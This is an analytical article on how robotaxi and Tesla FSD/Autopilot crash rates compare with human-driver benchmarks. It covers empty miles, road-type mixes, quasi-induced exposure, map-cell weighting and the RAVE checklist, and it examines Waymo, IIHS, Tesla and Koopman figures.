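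An empty car is as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one. The Waymo that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica had nobody in it. Whether empty miles matter to people outside the car depends on what the robotaxi replaces. At 56% occupancy, a Waymo drives about 1.8 miles for every mile with a passenger. If the passenger would otherwise have driven a private car over the same distance, the reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% per mile to about 68% per trip, and the reduction in pedestrian injury crashes falls from 93% to about 87%. If the passenger would have called a human driver, little changes, because Streetsblog California (2026) reports that human ride-hailing cars also travel almost half their miles without passengers. If the passenger would have taken a train, all of the robotaxi's crashes are additional to those that would have happened anyway.

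Teoh and colleagues note that additional traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Waymo replies that its cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it considers unrealistic. Waymo could have given a higher threshold. At 18% of the human crash rate, a Waymo would have to drive more than 5.5 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes went up, far more than empty driving alone could add.

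### Comparing crashes without any mileage

For companies that publish no mileage, every denominator above is out of reach. Jang's comparison of crash shares does not need one.

Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 separate crashes, of which 828 happened between 2021 and 2024. The national sample of police-reported crashes ends in 2024, so the comparison covers only those 828 and leaves out roughly two-thirds of the automated-vehicle crashes as too recent. Jang used a language model to assign a crash type to each narrative from the list that the national sample uses.

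Driverless crashes were hard to pick out because companies recorded the operator differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only "none" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators gives 576, of which 79% are Waymo's, so even the broader results mostly describe Waymo.

Turn-across-path crashes, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones under every definition Jang tried. With remote operators included, the turn-across-path share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the single-vehicle share was 0.19 to 0.56 times.

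The single-vehicle result is better supported than the turn-across-path result. The model tended to put too many crashes in the single-vehicle category, and correcting for this lowers the range to between 0.16 and 0.48. The model's coding of turn-across-path crashes cannot be checked directly because federal records do not give the vehicles' headings, but it would have to miss more than half of these crashes to explain the whole difference. Jang also counted, without using a language model, every crash in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. This method can only overstate the number of turn-across-path crashes, yet in most versions the driverless share was still below the human share. It rose to 1.24 times the human share after Jang reweighted the human crashes to match the conditions in which automated vehicles drive, so in that version the finding depends on the model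 having coded the narratives correctly.

Shares and rates are linked by

ratio of shares = (rate ratio for the crash type) ÷ (rate ratio for all crashes)

and without mileage the last term is unknown. If a company's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers overall, as Waymo's did in the IIHS study, a share ratio of 0.46 would mean 85% fewer turn-across-path crashes per mile. If they crashed three times as often, the same share ratio would mean 38% more.

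### Letting other drivers measure the exposure

Another technique, quasi-induced exposure, uses no mileage data and instead estimates how much a group drives from how often other drivers run into it. In a two-vehicle rear-end crash, the driver in front has usually done little to cause it, so the car in front is close to a random draw from the traffic.

Suppose a city records 1,000 rear-end crashes, and red cars are in front in 50 of them. That suggests red cars do about 5% of the driving. If their drivers were average, red cars should also hit the vehicle ahead in about 50 crashes. If they did so in only 20, the ratio would be 20/50, or 0.4, meaning red cars hit the vehicle ahead 60% less often than their share of traffic would predict.

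For human drivers as a whole, the ratio of times striking to times struck is 1. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars, meaning they strike about 12 times for every 100 times they are struck. This figure is based on recorded points of contact, not on the companies' narratives, and it ranged from 0.077 to 0.150 under different definitions of a reportable crash.

The method's main assumption is that other vehicles hit a group from behind in proportion to how much it drives. Robotaxis would violate this assumption if they braked abruptly, because other drivers would hit them more often. The method would then overestimate how much they drive, and the ratio would be too low. But the error would have to be very large to remove the difference. If abrupt braking doubled the number of times other cars ran into robotaxis, the corrected ratio would be 0.24. An eightfold increase would bring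 it to 1.

Waymo's published mileage makes it possible to check the method, and in this case the error is in the opposite direction. The IIHS counted 2 crashes in which Waymo's car was the striking vehicle and 13 in which it was struck, a ratio of 0.15, while Waymo's striking rate per mile was 0.09 times the human rate. The first figure is higher because other drivers hit Waymo's cars less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones, so the method underestimated how much Waymo drove. With so few crashes, the gap between the two figures could be due to chance.

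The ratio also does not measure how often either kind of crash happens. If a fleet hit other cars ten times as often and was hit by them ten times as often, its ratio would still be 0.121. Nor can the ratio be used for crashes between a car and a pedestrian, because they involve no second vehicle to serve as a sample of the traffic.

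## How much do highway miles flatter a crash rate?

In 2025, Teslas using FSD (Supervised) had 61% fewer serious collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas. But 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles. Over the same mix of roads, the reduction is about 49%. Highway miles may account for all of the advantage Tesla used to publish for Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system.

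Both Tesla systems are supervised driver assistance, so their crash rates reflect the software and the driver together. Waymo's driverless cars have the opposite problem, because Waymo compares them only with human driving on surface streets.

### Crashes and deaths on freeways

A freeway has no crossing traffic, no cyclists and almost no pedestrians, and a median usually separates the two directions. Drivers therefore avoid most of the situations that lead to crashes in cities. But they also travel faster, so the freeway's advantage may be smaller for more serious crashes.

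Two sets of human driving data can be used to estimate this effect. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) uses a study that recorded about 3,500 volunteers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company compiled for European approval of FSD (Supervised), includes data on Teslas that people drove manually in North America from January to October 2025. The Tesla rows below cover manually driven cars with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

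| Crashes counted | Freeways, per million miles | Other roads, per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers: all, including minor | 9.6 | 32.3 | 3.4 |
| Volunteers: police-reportable or worse | 3.9 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| Volunteers: severe | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Volunteers: airbag deployed | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.9 |
| Teslas: minor collision | 0.84 | 2.14 | 2.6 |
| Teslas: major collision | 0.21 | 0.75 | 3.5 |

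Tesla classes a collision as major if it deploys an airbag or another single-use restraint, and as minor if it changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds without deploying one.

Among the volunteers, the gap between freeways and other roads narrows as severity rises, as expected, but the airbag row is based on only about nine crashes. In the Tesla rows, which are based on tens of thousands of collisions, the gap widens with severity, possibly because cars on a freeway mostly travel in the same direction. They often collide at a small difference in speed, while a car crossing an intersection can be hit at the other car's full speed.

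Freeways also have fewer fatal crashes per mile, at least in cities. Waymo (2026) found that human drivers in the 50 most populous US urban areas were involved in fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Outside cities, many fast roads are not freeways and may have two-way traffic, no median and side roads joining at right angles. Koopman cites Pennsylvania data in which state highways without controlled access had 6.5 times as many deaths per mile as the Pennsylvania Turnpike, a toll freeway.

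The share of human driving done on highways also varies, so there is no single mix to compare with. The volunteers did 28% of their driving on freeways, while the Tesla owners did 46% of their manual driving on highways.

### Autopilot's quarterly reports

From 2018, Tesla published a short quarterly safety report with the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, for cars with only the active safety features switched on, and for all US driving. The reports did not give the number of crashes or miles behind these averages. Tesla counted a crash only if an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said corresponded to nearly any crash at about 12 mph or more.

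Autopilot was then meant mainly for freeways. To estimate how much this mattered, Goodall used a separate study of 28 cars around Boston, 25 of them Teslas. Drivers drove 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with a speed limit of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, compared with 30% of their manual miles.

The reports did not give Autopilot's crash rate on each kind of road, so Goodall had to infer it. The volunteers had crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them, counting police-reportable crashes and worse. Goodall assumed that the same ratio held for Teslas, with or without Autopilot. For the first quarter of 2021, the steps are:

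1. Autopilot's overall rate was 0.239 crashes per million miles. If its freeway rate was r, its rate elsewhere was 2.01r, and the average was 0.93r + 0.07 × 2.01r, or 1.07r.
2. Setting 1.07r equal to 0.239 gives 0.223 on freeways and 0.449 elsewhere.
3. With the volunteers' mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, these rates average 0.386.

The same steps barely change the manual rate, from 0.488 to 0.495, because its mileage mix was already close to the volunteers'. The adjustment therefore reduces Autopilot's advantage that quarter from 51% to 22%. Across all eleven quarters from mid-2018 to early 2021, it reduces the average advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot's adjusted rate is slightly worse than that of manual driving.

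This result depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio of off-freeway to freeway crash rates. If the ratio for Teslas were above about 2.3, Autopilot's average advantage would disappear. Tesla's own 2025 data give a ratio of 3.5 for manual driving, which would make Autopilot's crash rate about 34% higher than the manual rate. Some arterial roads have 55 mph limits and would have counted as freeways in the Boston data. Moving all of Tesla's arterials into the freeway group lowers the ratio to 3.2, but Autopilot's rate would still be about 25% higher.

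That does not prove Autopilot made driving more dangerous. The ratio may have been different in 2018, and a mileage mix from 28 cars may not represent the whole fleet. But the quarterly reports never provided good evidence of a benefit, and Goodall's 10% probably made Autopilot look safer than it was, partly because drivers tended to switch it off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which are riskier than staying in a lane.

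Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, an age group that makes up 12% of licensed US drivers and has by far the highest crash rate. Adjusting for the national age mix raised Tesla's reported crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment applies equally to Autopilot and manual driving, so it affects comparisons of Tesla drivers with the general public but not comparisons of Autopilot with manual driving.

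### The report that split highways from other roads

In November 2025 Tesla published a new kind of report on FSD (Supervised), with separate figures for highway and non-highway driving. Its headline claim was seven times fewer major collisions. Koopman calls the split "a good start" but argues that the report supports no useful conclusion about the system's safety.

Tesla reported 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. The first figure is 5.9 times the last. Koopman objects that the useful comparison is between FSD on and FSD off, 8.9 million miles against 5 million, which is a ratio of 1.8. The remaining factor of 3.3 is the difference between manually driven Teslas and the average US vehicle, which has nothing to do with FSD.

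That factor of 3.3 comes from a comparison across all roads, not highways alone. Tesla had no government figure for major collisions on highways, because the federal crash sample and the federal mileage data do not use matching road categories. Tesla instead took one national rate for all roads and split it in the same proportions as the crash rates of its own manually driven cars. If manual Teslas crashed at 40% of their overall rate on highways, for example, Tesla assumed that the average US vehicle did too. This method applies the difference between Teslas and other cars on all roads to highways, so it cannot show whether the average driver does relatively better or worse there.

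Tesla defends the method by citing the size of its US fleet, which has more than three million cars spread across every state. A fleet that large makes the ratio precise for Tesla drivers, but the ratio could still be wrong for other drivers.

The mileage mix may also make Tesla's US benchmarks too high. Tesla's split gives the average US vehicle about 0.67 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.98 elsewhere. For drivers with the Tesla owners' 46% highway share, these rates average 1.38, which should be close to the national rate Tesla began with. If Americans in general do only 28% of their driving on highways, like the volunteers, the average is 1.61. The split would then imply 17% more crashes than the national total, so both benchmarks would be too high by that amount.

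A larger distortion comes from what each side counts. The national rate uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and it includes every vehicle in those crashes. Tesla counts its own cars only if a restraint fired. Koopman expects this difference to make Tesla look better. In Waymo's human benchmarks, only about two in three vehicles in crashes with an airbag deployment had their own airbag deploy. This suggests that counting every vehicle raises the rate by about half, even before adding tow-away crashes in which no airbag deployed.

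Correcting for both problems would reduce the 5.9 to a roughly estimated 3.3, though accounting for crashes not reported to the police would raise it somewhat. The comparison would still be between new cars and a national fleet whose average age is over 12 years. Koopman adds that Teslas have unremarkable insurance records for injury claims, which is hard to reconcile with crashing about a third as often as the average car.

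### Testing Koopman's other objections

In one argument, Koopman multiplies two unlike ratios. Tesla's benchmarks show that the average US vehicle has 2.97 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as on them. Koopman also cites NHTSA's figure that the death rate is 1.92 times higher in rural areas. The product is a discrepancy of 5.7, which is large enough to outweigh any advantage for FSD.

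The two ratios can both be correct. One measures collisions and the other deaths, and rural crashes are more likely to kill, partly because of higher speeds. The ratios also divide roads differently, since rural roads include interstates and most non-highway driving by Tesla owners is on urban streets. Waymo's figure for fatal crashes in cities is 2.3 times higher on surface streets, which agrees in direction with Tesla's ratio. Goodall criticises an earlier adjustment of the Autopilot figures, by the writer Brad Templeton, for a similar mismatch, because it used national death rates to correct crash rates.

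Koopman is still right to be concerned that "highway" can cover very different roads, because the November report did not define the term clearly. The European evidence defines highways more clearly, as limited-access roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. A rural state route would normally count as an arterial.

Koopman also found an inconsistency in the non-highway data. Tesla uses its oldest cars, which lack active safety features, as a stand-in for the average US vehicle. Off highways, these cars averaged 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla's figure for the average vehicle was 505,000. In the 2025 North American data that Tesla compiled for European regulators, the old cars averaged about 629,000 miles, which roughly halves the gap. That estimate is based on 144 collisions, and its 95% interval is about 530,000 to 740,000 miles. The old Teslas still look somewhat better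 than Tesla's figure for the average vehicle, so the inconsistency is smaller but remains.

### Tesla's results by road class

The most useful comparison in the European evidence is between FSD and manual driving in Teslas with active safety features, and it doesn't use the US average. Tesla froze the data in October 2025 for an audit with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The data cover 1.91 billion FSD miles and 25 billion manual miles.

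| Road class | FSD miles (millions) | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions | FSD rate | Manual rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 63% | 46% | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) |
| Arterial | 201 | 11% | 10% | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) |
| Urban collector | 423 | 22% | 33% | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.59) |
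| Local access | 82 | 4% | 11% | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) |

Arterials carry through traffic, urban collectors run within towns, and local access roads serve particular addresses.

FSD had 45% fewer major collisions per mile on highways, 69% fewer on arterials, 50% fewer on urban collectors and 40% fewer on local streets. This is much better evidence than the Autopilot reports, because Tesla measured the crash rate on each class of road instead of leaving others to infer it.

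Dividing collisions by miles gives a pooled rate of 0.200 major collisions per million miles for FSD and 0.507 for manual driving. The next table uses the standardisation described earlier to show how the pooled reduction changes when both groups have the same mileage mix.

| Mileage mix | FSD rate | Manual rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |
| FSD's mix for both | 0.200 | 0.394 | 49% |
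| Manual mix for both | 0.262 | 0.507 | 48% |
| Mix of manual Tesla driving in Europe | 0.245 | 0.488 | 50% |
| Local streets only | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |

Once the road mixes match, the pooled reduction stays close to half because most road classes have similar rate ratios. The crash rate itself varies far more across road classes. FSD's rate on local streets is three times its pooled rate of 0.200, so the pooled rate would be a poor forecast for a fleet working mainly in residential areas.

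A changing mix of roads can also hide an improvement. Highways made up 73% of FSD miles in early 2024 and 62% in October 2025. The pooled crash rate fell by 20% between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025. If drivers had used FSD on the 2025 mix of roads in both years, it would have fallen by about 29%. All of that improvement came from non-highway roads. The highway rate rose by 17%, but there were only 29 highway collisions in 2024, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

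Several of Koopman's objections concern crashes that Tesla may have missed. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD only if the system was active within the last five seconds before the crash, whereas NHTSA's reporting order uses 30. A violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it, and NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's crash reporting. At the manual rates, FSD's miles would have produced about 753 major collisions, and Tesla counted 382. For FSD's advantage to disappear, Tesla would need to have missed about 370, nearly as many as it counted. That seems unlikely, especially as destroyed equipment would hide some manual crashes too. A smaller undercount could still remove much of the advantage.

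### Drivers choose when to use FSD

Miles driven on the same class of road can still differ in other ways. Tesla states that it could not control for traffic density, weather, road surface, time of day, lighting, or how complicated the situation was. Any of these could affect when a driver turns FSD on. The company describes its results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 20% of the miles on some class of road are difficult, because of heavy rain or dense traffic, and have five times the crash rate of the rest. Manual drivers who cover all these miles will have 1.8 times the crash rate of the easy miles alone. If other drivers use FSD only on the easy miles, and it drives as well as a person, it will appear to have 44% fewer crashes per mile. That is about the size of the reductions on highways and local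 streets. Real drivers are unlikely to sort their miles so neatly, so selection probably explains only part of the reduction, but we can't tell from the data how much.

Tesla's lane-change results suggest that selection can have a large effect on crash rates. Over about seven weeks in late 2025, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. FSD's rate was 99% lower, compared with 52% lower for all minor collisions on highways. Some of the difference may be skill, but the two groups of lane changes are probably not equally dangerous, because a driver who swerves to avoid something is usually steering by hand, and FSD can often wait for a clear gap.

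The cars also differ. Tesla restricted the FSD group to vehicles with Hardware 4, its newer onboard computer and cameras, but describes no such restriction for the manual group. Koopman suggests that owners who pay for FSD may be more careful drivers than those who don't, or may live in places with better roads.

Tesla offers controlled tests in Europe as a partial answer. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collision "due to" FSD's performance. At the North American rate for major and minor collisions combined, that distance would produce about 0.6 collisions on average, so a clean record was slightly more likely than not. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities and broke the results down by weather and time of day. These test specific manoeuvres under trained supervision and do not measure how often ordinary owners crash.

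Adjusting for road type cannot correct for crashes that the collision definitions leave out. A 2,000 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph loses only about 1 mph, well below the 5 mph needed to count as a minor collision. Unless a restraint fires, Tesla would probably not count the crash, however badly it hurt the pedestrian. The reductions on urban collectors and local streets are therefore mostly reductions in crashes with vehicles and solid objects. They give little information about crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are most common on those roads.

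### Waymo's freeway miles

Waymo and IIHS both leave freeways out of the human benchmark, which is the right choice for cars that drive on surface streets. Adding human freeway miles would lower the benchmark crash rate and make Waymo's cars look worse than they are.

Including freeway miles in the human benchmark would have a moderate effect on Waymo's result. Waymo's safety hub reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment than the surface-street benchmark. If the human drivers had done 28% of their miles on freeways, and crashes there were 3.5 times rarer per mile, as for manually driven Teslas, the benchmark would fall by a fifth and the reduction would be 77%. With the Tesla owners' highway share of 46%, the reduction would be 73%.

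Waymo's driverless cars now use freeways too, which could create a mismatch in the other direction. The company says on the hub that its freeway mileage is still limited, so it focuses on surface streets and plans to report the two separately once it has enough miles. It also says the analysis includes all crashes in driverless operation, but it doesn't say whether the 271.3 million miles include freeway miles. If they do, Waymo is comparing some easier miles with a benchmark for harder roads.

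The downloadable data do not resolve this. According to Waymo's release notes for the hub (2025), one file gives mileage by city and another by map cells of about half a square mile. Neither separates freeway miles from street miles, and a cell that contains a freeway usually contains ordinary streets too. The crash file has no field for road type, but it describes each crash's location. A researcher could therefore count the freeway crashes by hand, but could not calculate a rate without the matching mileage.

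For now, the error in the headline figure is probably small. If a tenth of the miles were on freeways, a benchmark with the same mix would lower the 82% reduction to about 80%. But the overall figure could conceal poor freeway driving. If 5% of Waymo's miles, or about 14 million, were on freeways, human drivers would have about 6 crashes with an airbag deployment over that distance. Waymo's cars could have had 12 of their 80 such crashes on freeways, twice the human rate, and the overall reduction would still be about 81%.

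Separate figures for freeways and surface streets would not take very long to produce. If human drivers have roughly 0.46 airbag crashes per million freeway miles, as assumed here, a fleet could show a lower rate after about 7 million freeway miles without such a crash. Waymo has already calculated separate human fatal-crash rates for freeways and surface streets in 50 urban areas, so at least some of the benchmark exists, but Waymo's own freeway mileage is missing.

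## How are human benchmarks matched to the same streets?

Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles according to Waymo's safety hub, and 1.27 according to IIHS. Both figures exclude freeways. Most of the gap exists because the two sources cover different streets. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks nearly agree when unreported crashes are handled the same way in both, and Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either benchmark.

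Human crash rates vary widely between places. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston. As a benchmark, a national average would be about three times too high for Boston and three times too low for Memphis.

### County, vehicle type and road type

In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) took human driving data from police records and public mileage estimates for 2022. They kept only the counties where robotaxis operate, then removed heavy trucks and motorcycles, because robotaxis are ordinary passenger cars, and finally removed freeways.

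Each step has to apply to the miles as well as the crashes. Limiting the miles to passenger vehicles requires an assumption, because county mileage figures don't separate cars from trucks. The researchers used the passenger-vehicle share for urban areas across the state.

The table shows how police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles change at each step. The last row adds the street weighting described below.

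| Human drivers included | US | Phoenix (Maricopa County) | Los Angeles County | San Francisco County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 3.29 | 3.91 | 2.63 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 3.43 | 3.93 | 2.81 | 4.39 |
| Passenger vehicles, surface streets | 4.10 | 4.31 | 3.39 | 5.86 |
| The same, weighted by Waymo's miles | – | 4.91 | 4.10 | 8.08 |

Each step raises the human crash rate, which makes an automated fleet look better. In San Francisco the benchmark nearly doubles, so a fleet with 4 crashes per million miles would be 6% below the first figure and 50% below the last. The steps are still reasonable for a fleet that stays off freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, has since added benchmarks for fleets that do use freeways.

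### Weighting each map cell

A county still contains both busy downtown streets and quiet suburbs. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divided each county into map cells averaging 1.27 square kilometres, or about half a square mile. They calculated the human crash rate in each cell and averaged these rates according to where Waymo's cars drove:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (fleet's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) ÷ fleet's total miles

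This is indirect standardisation, with map cells in place of road types. Here is an invented county with three cells:

| Cell | Human miles (millions) | Human crashes | Human rate | Fleet miles (millions) | Crashes expected of humans over the fleet's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 10 | 80 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Inner suburb | 30 | 120 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Outer suburb | 60 | 120 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
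| Total | 100 | 320 | 3.2 | 10 | 56 |

Human drivers average 3.2 crashes per million miles across the county. If they drove where the fleet drives, they would average 5.6. A fleet with 14 crashes in 10 million miles, or 1.4 per million, is 56% below the county average but 75% below this weighted benchmark.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless miles up to June 2024. For injury crashes, the weighting raised the human benchmark by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. Waymo's cars did a larger share of their driving than people did in commercial districts and on the routes between dense areas, and a smaller share in residential districts.

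The weighting does not automatically favour Waymo, because it can also lower the benchmark. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the weighted benchmark was at first below the city average. It rose above the average as the service spread to the northeast of the city. In Los Angeles, the weighting made almost no difference to the benchmark for serious injuries.

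The effect seems to have shrunk in the hub's current benchmarks. The 2022 county rates, corrected for unreported crashes, were 5.82 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, 2.26 in Los Angeles and 1.81 in Phoenix. The hub's benchmarks are only 15% higher in San Francisco, 10% higher in Los Angeles and 8% higher in Phoenix. A smaller effect would be expected if the service has spread into calmer areas, but updates to the underlying crash data could also explain it.

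A cell of half a square mile can contain both a dangerous main road and quiet side streets, and the method assumes that Waymo's cars use them in the same proportions as human drivers do. If they avoid the main road, the benchmark is too high.

The traffic data also lack figures for individual local roads, so the method spreads a county's mileage across cells according to traffic on larger roads. This can assign too few miles to a cell full of side streets, which makes its crash rate too high. Chen and colleagues chose fairly large cells partly because police often record crash locations imprecisely. They note that large cells tend to move the benchmark closer to the county average.

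### What the RAVE checklist asks for

In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to agree on good practice for studies like these. The resulting *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) makes fifteen recommendations on the validity, transparency and interpretation of crash comparisons. Waymo says the checklist is being developed into an international standard.

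The central recommendation is to make the automated and human data comparable in both crashes and exposure. For anything that might distort the comparison, such as road type or time of day, the checklist sets out three steps:

1. Identify the factors that affect crash risk.
2. Check how much exposure to each factor differs between the groups, and how strongly it affects risk.
3. Deal with the difference by restricting the data, reweighting it or analysing each setting separately.

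When researchers are unsure of an assumption, they should show how the result changes under others, or choose the one that makes the automated fleet look worse. They should describe the mix of driving in both groups, measure the uncertainty, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. The checklist also advises against using results for minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones, because the causes may differ.

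It doesn't prescribe a data source or method, so two studies can follow it and reach very different benchmarks. People who built the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks helped write it, and those two benchmarks differ by a factor of five in San Francisco.

Scanlon and colleagues recommended comparing injury crashes with the human rate both before and after correcting that rate for unreported crashes, to give a range. But the hub's headline figure of 82% fewer injury crashes uses only the corrected rate. The uncorrected rate would give about 74%.

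### Why San Francisco has two human crash rates

The next table compares human injury crashes per million miles in the two sources. The middle column leaves out the hub's 32% under-reporting correction because IIHS does not make one.

| Area | Hub | Hub without correction | IIHS | Hub without correction ÷ IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.0 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 | 1.0 |
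| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 | 1.6 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

The San Francisco gap comes mainly from the area covered. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including Oakland, and not just the county where Waymo's cars drove. The human rate in 2022 was 1.39 across that wider area, while Scanlon and colleagues found 3.98 in the county alone, before any correction or street weighting, so the difference in area accounts for a factor of 2.9.

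The two sets of records are consistent with each other. In 2022, the county had 3,426 vehicles in injury crashes and the urbanised area had 11,511, so the county had about 30% of the region's injury crash involvements on little more than a tenth of its surface-street miles. The rest of the region had an unremarkable rate of about 1.1.

Street weighting, along with any later data updates, raises the county's figure from 3.98 to 4.56, a factor of about 1.15. The last factor, 1.09, comes from the time period. In the federal data, surface-street mileage in the San Francisco area rose 29% in 2024 while crashes fell slightly, which lowered the IIHS rate for 2022 to 2024 to 1.27.

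Teoh and colleagues suspect that the jump reflects a data error or a change in state reporting. Phoenix had the opposite problem in 2024, when mileage fell by 18% but crashes barely changed. Without the 2024 data, the IIHS rate for Phoenix would be about 1.26, so the exact match at 1.33 is partly luck.

Police recording could also contribute to San Francisco's higher injury crash rate, if officers there record minor injuries that officers elsewhere ignore. But serious injury crashes, which officers are less likely to overlook, are also about three times as frequent there as in Maricopa County (0.31 against 0.10 per million miles). Airbag crashes are only 36% more frequent. A dense city where cars often hit pedestrians and cyclists at moderate speeds would produce this pattern, because such crashes injure people without setting off airbags.

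Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in area but defend using the whole urbanised area. People drive throughout it, its boundaries are standard, and federal mileage figures already exist for it. Estimating mileage for a single county without its freeways takes more time and assumptions. A simple benchmark also lets outside researchers update the comparison quickly, without relying on a company's method.

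The county benchmark is clearly better for comparing Waymo's cars with people driving on the same streets, because a driver in suburban Oakland doesn't face the traffic of downtown San Francisco. The regional benchmark is more useful as a cautious lower limit, or for estimating what would happen if the cars spread across the region.

The choice of San Francisco benchmark affects the hub's national result because the city accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco alone, while keeping the correction for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%.

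A harsher test uses the uncorrected IIHS rates in all four cities. Waymo's cars would then have about 53% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This test is probably too harsh, because the hub counts every alleged injury in a Waymo crash, including some that police would never record.

### Results by city

The next table shows how much lower Waymo's crash rates were than each human benchmark. The IIHS columns cover 2021 to 2024, and the hub columns run to June 2026.

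| City | IIHS: Waymo crashes | IIHS: police-reportable | IIHS: injury | Hub: injury | Hub: airbag in any vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | −76% | −81% | −71% | −77% |
| San Francisco | 25 | −35% | −76% | −90% | −84% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | −71% | −77% | −65% | −77% |
| Austin | 2 | +3% | no injury crashes | −84% | −90% |
| Atlanta | – | – | – | −87% | −92% |

The Austin increase means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there. Waymo had two crashes over that distance, and human drivers would have had 1.9. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one-eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

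Waymo's 35% reduction in San Francisco is probably an underestimate because of how California records crashes. Police there must submit reports of injury crashes but not of crashes that only damage property, and some agencies submit few or none of the latter. Injury crashes make up 68% of police-reported crashes in San Francisco County, compared with 29% nationally. If the share in the wider IIHS area matched the national 29%, the human rate there would be about 4.3 crashes per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's reduction would be about 64%. Some of the difference in injury share may be real, so the true reduction could be smaller than 64%. The 76% reduction in injury crashes avoids this problem but is based on only five Waymo crashes.

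The two sources also rank the cities differently. Phoenix has the largest injury reduction in the IIHS data, while San Francisco has the largest among the same cities on the hub. The hub's ranking comes mostly from differences in the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 to 6.71 per million miles. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. San Francisco's higher percentage therefore doesn't show that the software drives best there.

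An analysis for insurers also suggests caution about relying on a single city's record. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four urban areas to estimate how much weight an insurer should give each city's own record. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more than half of the estimate for any city should come from the fleet's experience elsewhere.

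### Time of day, weather and speed limits

The hub weights its benchmark by location but not by time of day, because the public traffic data give only yearly averages. In San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found that 40% of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% of human miles. Adjusting for time of day raised the human benchmark by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. The human data were from 2016, and the researchers could not adjust for time and location together.

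A newer Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, adjusts the human benchmark for both where and when Waymo's cars drive. It uses hourly traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic data company, and covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times their usual crash rate. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, 86% fewer airbag crashes and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury.

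The injury figure matches the hub's, so the missing time adjustment probably doesn't distort the headline result much. In every time window, the automated vehicles had significantly lower rates of injury and airbag crashes than human drivers.

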